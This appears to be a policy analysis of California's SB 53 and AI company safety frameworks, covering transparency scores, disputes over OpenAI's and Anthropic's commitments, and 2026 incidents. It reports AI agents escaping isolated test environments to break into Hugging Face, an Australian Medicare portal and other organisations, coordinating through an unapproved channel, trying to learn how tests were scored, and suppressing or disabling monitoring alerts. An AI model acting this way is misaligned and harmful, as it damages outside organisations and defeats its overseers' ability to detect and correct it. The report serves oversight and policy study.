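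The two averages are hard to compare because the researchers also changed the test. They added questions about how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track usage, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The nine companies that appear in both editions all wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to prepare the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. In 2024, companies' reports revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average, so a company that stops participating can lose points without removing anything from its website.

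Still, a company becomes less open when it refuses to answer questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that transparency has declined since 2024. Most of the nine companies' scores fell, although IBM's and Writer's rose significantly. This edition came out in December 2025, a few weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so it can't show what the law achieved. It does support one argument for the law, that companies may withdraw voluntary disclosures that become inconvenient.

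The index covers much that has little to do with catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines safety frameworks, the documents that matter most under SB 53. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

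They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion. It might take its audit policy from one company and its policy on risk officers from another.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much to accept | 17% | 39% |
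| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The criteria come from an earlier proposal that drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its lead author also worked on the review. A low score therefore partly reflects a company's disagreement with SaferAI about good risk management. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that they assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not its quality.

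The peer ceiling is more persuasive than the raw scores because at least one company has already written down each practice it includes. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. For example, a company could appoint a senior risk officer without knowing how to measure a model's ability to deceive. Yet the median score for having one was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

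### Promises that are hard to break

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions like pausing development. Such wording commits them to almost nothing. The companies also often left unclear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

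Some companies judged their risks relative to those of competitors. If every developer promises to be no more dangerous than its rivals, they can all become more dangerous together without breaking that promise.

The frameworks were weakest on looking for previously unidentified risks, where most companies scored close to zero. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. According to Cobo, a digital wallet company, more recent research by Guidelight AI Standards found that most of five leading developers had yet to publish or demonstrate a comprehensive plan for containing a rogue model. That account is second-hand, and a developer may have good reason to keep parts of such a plan secret.

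Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, which should make the two easier to tell apart.

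### The first alleged breach

The first public dispute under SB 53 was over a definite promise in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and began less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety work, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

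*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

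Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked the relevant ability. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but it could easily have avoided the argument by revising the sentence before the release. Instead, it published the clarification along with the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires companies only to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

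The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The issue came up again in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards it had promised for large-scale internal use of models.

The Midas Project could make its original accusation only because OpenAI had written down a specific condition and response. The dispute therefore gives other developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

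### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic had already separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

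Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework it adopts under SB 53. A company may be more willing to try an ambitious safety measure if it won't be fined when the measure fails. But readers now have to check which document contains a promise. The law's duty to comply covers the framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably wouldn't violate that duty, though the law's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

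In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives an explanation based on competition rather than legal liability, reporting that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had moved its legal commitments into a separate compliance framework two months before it removed the pledge from its voluntary policy, so the removal did little to reduce its exposure to fines under SB 53. The removal is therefore weak evidence that companies promise less when the law binds them to their commitments. It does show the limits of Anthropic's own argument that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", because the law did not prevent Anthropic from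 publicly giving up one of its best-known commitments. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification.

OpenAI followed with its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its safety work, while the new document would explain how its practices met legal requirements in California and Europe. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It does not repeat the rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and nothing in it requires safeguards against a deceptive model once the model's cyber abilities reach a certain level.

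The timing suggests that OpenAI may have learned to promise less, but European Union rules could also explain it. EU officials were due to gain enforcement powers in August, so OpenAI had reason to publish a document that followed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI uses the same text as the public summary that the code allows and as its entire safety framework for California, so the Californian version may lack details that only the EU's AI Office sees.

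The new laws also seem to have led OpenAI to write about more risks. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the European code names among its main risks. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. If so, the laws led OpenAI to discuss more dangers while making less specific promises about them. Vague frameworks were already common before SB 53 applied, as SaferAI's low scores in 2025 show, so the law can't be their only cause.

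### Information and paperwork

Parts of OpenAI's document are informative. It divides dangerous abilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical abilities if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could find a small increase every time, even if the total increase became large.

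The company also discloses limits that help officials see where its testing is weak. Its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and has no tiers, and it says it can't fully study AI help with nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

Other passages contain little that a reader didn't already know. OpenAI says that it has a response plan for AI safety incidents, but not how it would stop a runaway model. It also says that it will report incidents to the authorities within the required deadlines, which is already a legal duty. The company's legal department oversees changes to the framework and decides which ones are necessary. The document also describes incident response as "27/7/365", a misprint for "24/7/365".

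METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, is a useful comparison. It labels passages as coming from the European code, SB 53 or elsewhere.

| Subject | METR's template | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests during development | Each time effective computing power doubles, and at several other named points | "From time to time", at "appropriate trigger points" |
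| Safeguards at a given danger level | One version requires identity checks before customers can use advanced cyber abilities | "Appropriate" measures, suited to the model and its release |
| Outside evaluators | Receive the most capable versions of a model, with an exception for similarly safe models | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Review every six months | Required, with three exceptions | Required, with almost the same three exceptions |

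The two texts nearly match on the last item because both follow the European code. Elsewhere, OpenAI usually chose the looser wording. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the template describes an imaginary developer that never has to keep its promises, and OpenAI does commit to testing models before deployment. METR also warns that it doesn't consider its template state of the art or believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy the whole template and have a framework that looks thorough without having tested anything.

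Release documents usually contain more evidence than frameworks, but they can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. To judge whether the improvement is enough, readers would also need to know how often attacks still succeed and how much damage a successful one could do.

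### Missing tiers and a lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own new framework. The group said OpenAI had not published risk tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report that relays Fortune's account, says the framework calls for each new model to receive a tier in all four risk categories.

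OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

The new framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. The company promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework contains no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI had none to publish. OpenAI also promised to review the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it did not clearly promise to publish the result for each model.

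For cyberattacks, the missing tier may make little difference. The third tier describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks without human help, which is close to what OpenAI means by "critical". Loss of control is the more serious omission. If the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it, as the Midas Project says, readers can't use that framework to infer the missing answer. OpenAI would be in a weaker position if it had assessed loss of control and left the result out of its transparency report, or had never made the assessment its framework describes.

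Both disputes are about how to read OpenAI's own wording, and a court could settle them. But when California sued OpenAI on November 16, it did so on different grounds. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The suit concerns the escape of OpenAI's models in July, but according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive and says its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations.

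OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that no court has ruled on the state's allegations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But it is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, which could matter more to the company than a fine.

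### Who would check the documents

So far, a watchdog group and journalists have done much of the public checking of whether developers follow their frameworks. They can compare published documents, but they can't see whether a test took place. ARI criticises SB 53 for this lack of verification and notes that Governor Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

The most detailed study of how California should put SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify*, which researchers from GovAI and other organisations wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie published it on November 10, 2026, as a guide for officials, and it does not assess which companies have complied. It treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies reveal what they know while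 legislators decide what to do next.

The Carnegie report identifies several decisions California faces as it starts implementation, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The first is a surprising decision to still face so long after companies had to publish their frameworks. If officials haven't decided how much detail is enough, a company can't be sure its framework is adequate, and the attorney general would find it harder to prove that it isn't.

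On verification, the report says California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems. It also says the state should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates its own development. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says the state should take further steps.

The contributors' later jobs illustrate how hard it may be for the state to build expertise. One of the writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, now works at OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state recruits from the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises, and the companies can usually pay more. The moves don't discredit the report, because all three finished their work on it before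 changing jobs.

In his executive order of September 18, Newsom asked experts to consider much stronger checks. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes proposals to have companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an independent body considers adequate, and to place the verifiers inside the companies' laboratories. It also mentions a proposal for outsiders to write the safety plans, which would mean companies could no longer choose their own promises.

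Verification alone would do little for a vague framework. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" outside advice, for example, would pass inspection even if the company had never asked anyone. The baseline standards Newsom proposed in November would address this problem. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Inspectors would then have a definite requirement to check, because the state would have decided part of what the company must do.

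In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan but points out that none of it is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to carry the proposals forward when he takes office in January.

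## What the incidents of 2026 showed about reporting duties

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. California's SB 53 had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but the state decided that the best known of these break-ins didn't qualify as one. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from a victim, reports the companies chose to publish, and a state investigation.

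### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and into Hugging Face's production database.

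| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Somebody had attacked its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models had done it after escaping from a test |
| August 26 | OpenAI, with outside reviews by METR and Redwood Research | How many agents took part and how they worked together |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 losses of control during testing |

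METR's unusually informative review found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. California's incident form calls for a date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, so a developer could complete it without revealing any of these findings.

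OpenAI also disclosed its role sooner than the American state laws would have required had they covered the attack. It concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and, as the Associated Press reports, announced the incident on July 21. Counted from July 20, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 and California's 15-day deadline on August 4.

The delay came before OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened that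 delay. A duty to monitor models during tests might have shortened it, but that would require developers to act as well as report.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident mostly supports the state's conclusion.

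Nobody has reported that the attack involved stealing a frontier model's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack also caused far less harm than the law calls catastrophic.

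The remaining category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt, but the exception arguably doesn't apply here because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. The state could reasonably answer that escaping from a test environment isn't deception.

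That answer works less well for a later discovery. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Hiding an alert from the people meant to see it is much closer to deception. If the behaviour also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it to the state. It may have done so, but outsiders can't tell, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

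SB 53 covers some rogue AI incidents but still leaves a substantial gap. If a model breaks into a company's database and stops there, the incident is a near miss, and officials learn about it only if the developer volunteers the information or the model was deceptive enough to require a report.

No other law filled the gap in July. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties had not yet taken effect, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2.

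### Australia's Medicare portal and Anthropic's three breaches

IBTimes UK reports that California also alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The access involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the access only in September, and until then it could not check what data the models had accessed or fix the weakness they had used.

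On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report this access either, since nobody is known to have been hurt. A broader definition alone would not have helped Australia much, because developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services and the law doesn't make anyone tell the victim. Officials in Sacramento could have known about the access for months without officials in Canberra knowing. A duty to notify the affected organisation would have been more useful, although the deadline would still have depended on when OpenAI discovered the access.

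Anthropic made a similar disclosure on July 30. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions that Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that the models included Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally.

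SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report these breaches, for the same reasons. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed to the public how many organisations its models had entered and which models were responsible. It did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have led Anthropic to search its own records, though it could already have been investigating.

An earlier report might have been most useful to other developers. If Anthropic had noticed a breach in April and shared the cause, OpenAI would have had a good reason to check its own test environments before July. SB 53 is badly suited to passing on such warnings because the only sharing it requires of officials is an annual, anonymised report. To prevent a second accident, someone would have to read the first report and alert other companies within days.

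### What the count of 80 can and cannot show

The complaint says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That comparison may be misleading because, as IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent briefly opening a forbidden web page and the attack on Hugging Face might each count as one loss of control.

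The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's three, because OpenAI counted losses of control while Anthropic counted organisations breached. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or kept quiet. Two companies' reports about themselves are good evidence that these accidents happen, but not of how common they are across the industry.

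If SB 53 had covered every loss of control, officials could have received dozens of reports from OpenAI alone. They might have spotted a pattern, such as several escapes through the same kind of weakness, before an agent did serious damage. But they might also have missed important reports among trivial ones, which is why the governor's panel recommended starting with a narrow list. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would have this problem because it makes loss of control reportable without defining it.

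### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general used the companies' disclosures almost immediately. In August a coalition of them wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "facts already in the public record" suggested OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", although OpenAI was still testing it. The mistake matters because SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a developer releases a model.

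California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on November 16. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

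The state argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim is about OpenAI's conduct, so the company could lose it even if everything it had published were true.

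The claim about misleading statements depends on disclosure. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) lists "misleading statements to consumers and the public" among the alleged violations. A company that publishes a false account of its safety work can therefore face legal consequences even without an AI-specific law.

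Bonta also uses OpenAI's more candid reports against it. According to the Associated Press, he cites the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Using such reports as evidence is legitimate, but lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. A reporting mandate can reduce this problem by removing the choice to stay silent on the subjects it covers.

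The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the company's published reports and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 would have required, but may still have withheld a full list of the other incidents.

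That dispute also shows that the state's knowledge is limited. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer, so the attorney general's office had to use its general investigative powers, and OpenAI gave it the figure of 80. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

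AFP mentions another lawsuit about reporting, in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a mass school shooting. That case concerns a dangerous user, and incident duties designed for models that escape their developer's control would do little to settle when a company must report a customer to the police.

### Anthropic's proposal to go beyond transparency

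Anthropic changed its position before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is improving so quickly. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

In the accompanying policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that met the compute and spending thresholds would be covered even if it sold nothing.

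| Anthropic's proposal | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research | Run the tests promised in the developer's own framework |
| Publish an overall risk report every six months | Publish a report with each new model, and send confidential summaries of internal risks to the state |
| Engage an independent evaluator, who publishes a review | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
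| Maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders | Describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Give government a way to block or deter dangerous models | Nothing equivalent |

Anthropic wants readers of the public version of a risk report to be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone who has seen everything. Only a person with full access can tell whether a report achieves this, so the evaluator would read the unredacted version, question the developer and judge whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would also be largely free to publish criticism, as long as it didn't reveal confidential information.

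Anthropic offers several ways to give government the power to block models. Under one, an agency could act only if required documents were missing, the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little access, or an assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In the last case, the government could restrict a model because of its developer's own truthful report. This is clearly substantive regulation, and it gives the developer a reason to understate the risk, so the scheme depends heavily on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic suggests that government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, which would stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

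The proposal leaves SB 53's biggest gap largely open. Like SB 53, it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so it wouldn't clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed a month later. It does improve on SB 53 by requiring developers to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, and by allowing the 15-day deadline to start once they had facts that would lead them to reasonably believe an incident had happened.

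### OpenAI's requests and the White House accord

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported on August 24 that after the attack OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed. Engadget dates that opposition to 2024, when California was debating SB 1047, but OpenAI's warning about the "CEQA of AI innovation" came in 2025 and concerned SB 53 itself.

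OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition doesn't require an injury, so it fits the Hugging Face attack well and would probably include the access to Australian data. A duty to monitor would also help companies notice incidents early enough to report them.

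OpenAI also wanted developers to strengthen security so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls. Both requests go beyond disclosure, since a developer that truthfully reported that it doesn't monitor its tests still wouldn't comply. They would require relatively little extra work from OpenAI because it had already promised to improve its own safeguards, but its rivals would have to do the same.

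On September 9, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It then signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) announced on September 29. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

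OpenAI could sign the accord without contradicting its request for a law, since a company can prefer binding rules and still accept the weaker ones on offer. The promised auditor goes further than SB 53 on paper, but in practice the accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023. Legislators passed SB 53 partly because they didn't think such promises were reliable enough.

### Did disclosure prepare the way for stronger rules or delay them?

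The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the best case that disclosure worked. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and notes that dangers once considered hypothetical are now documented. Events after July partly fit this account. The public record gave the attorneys general grounds to act, OpenAI asked for stricter duties, and in November Governor Newsom proposed baseline standards and emergency powers.

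Congress may also take up incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want congressional oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

This is better evidence for disclosure in general than for SB 53. Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI and its reviewers explained it voluntarily, and the figure of 80 came from the attorney general's investigation. No publicly known part of this record came from an incident report that SB 53 required. Anthropic had called for stronger rules before the attack, and Illinois enacted mandatory audits five days before it began, so the incidents alone can't explain the change.

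Critics argue that legislators should have required more than disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the law lost provisions on safety and liability. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the original bill, SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have approved the original.

SB 1047's best-known provisions probably would not have stopped the attack. Its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models didn't address a model that escaped from a test before release. The ability to shut a model down helps only if someone knows to use it, and OpenAI found out too late. Outside audits might have done more if the auditors had examined the test environment.

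Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so SB 53 did not displace it. The argument about delay is more convincing for the terms that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025, such as the duty to report every theft of model weights. New York's final law also ended up close to California's, which suggests that a modest law can become a model for others. But Illinois used much of the same model and added audits.

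Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. Its members intend to find out what happened by asking their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Until a federal reporting duty exists, they will depend on what those contacts are willing to tell them.
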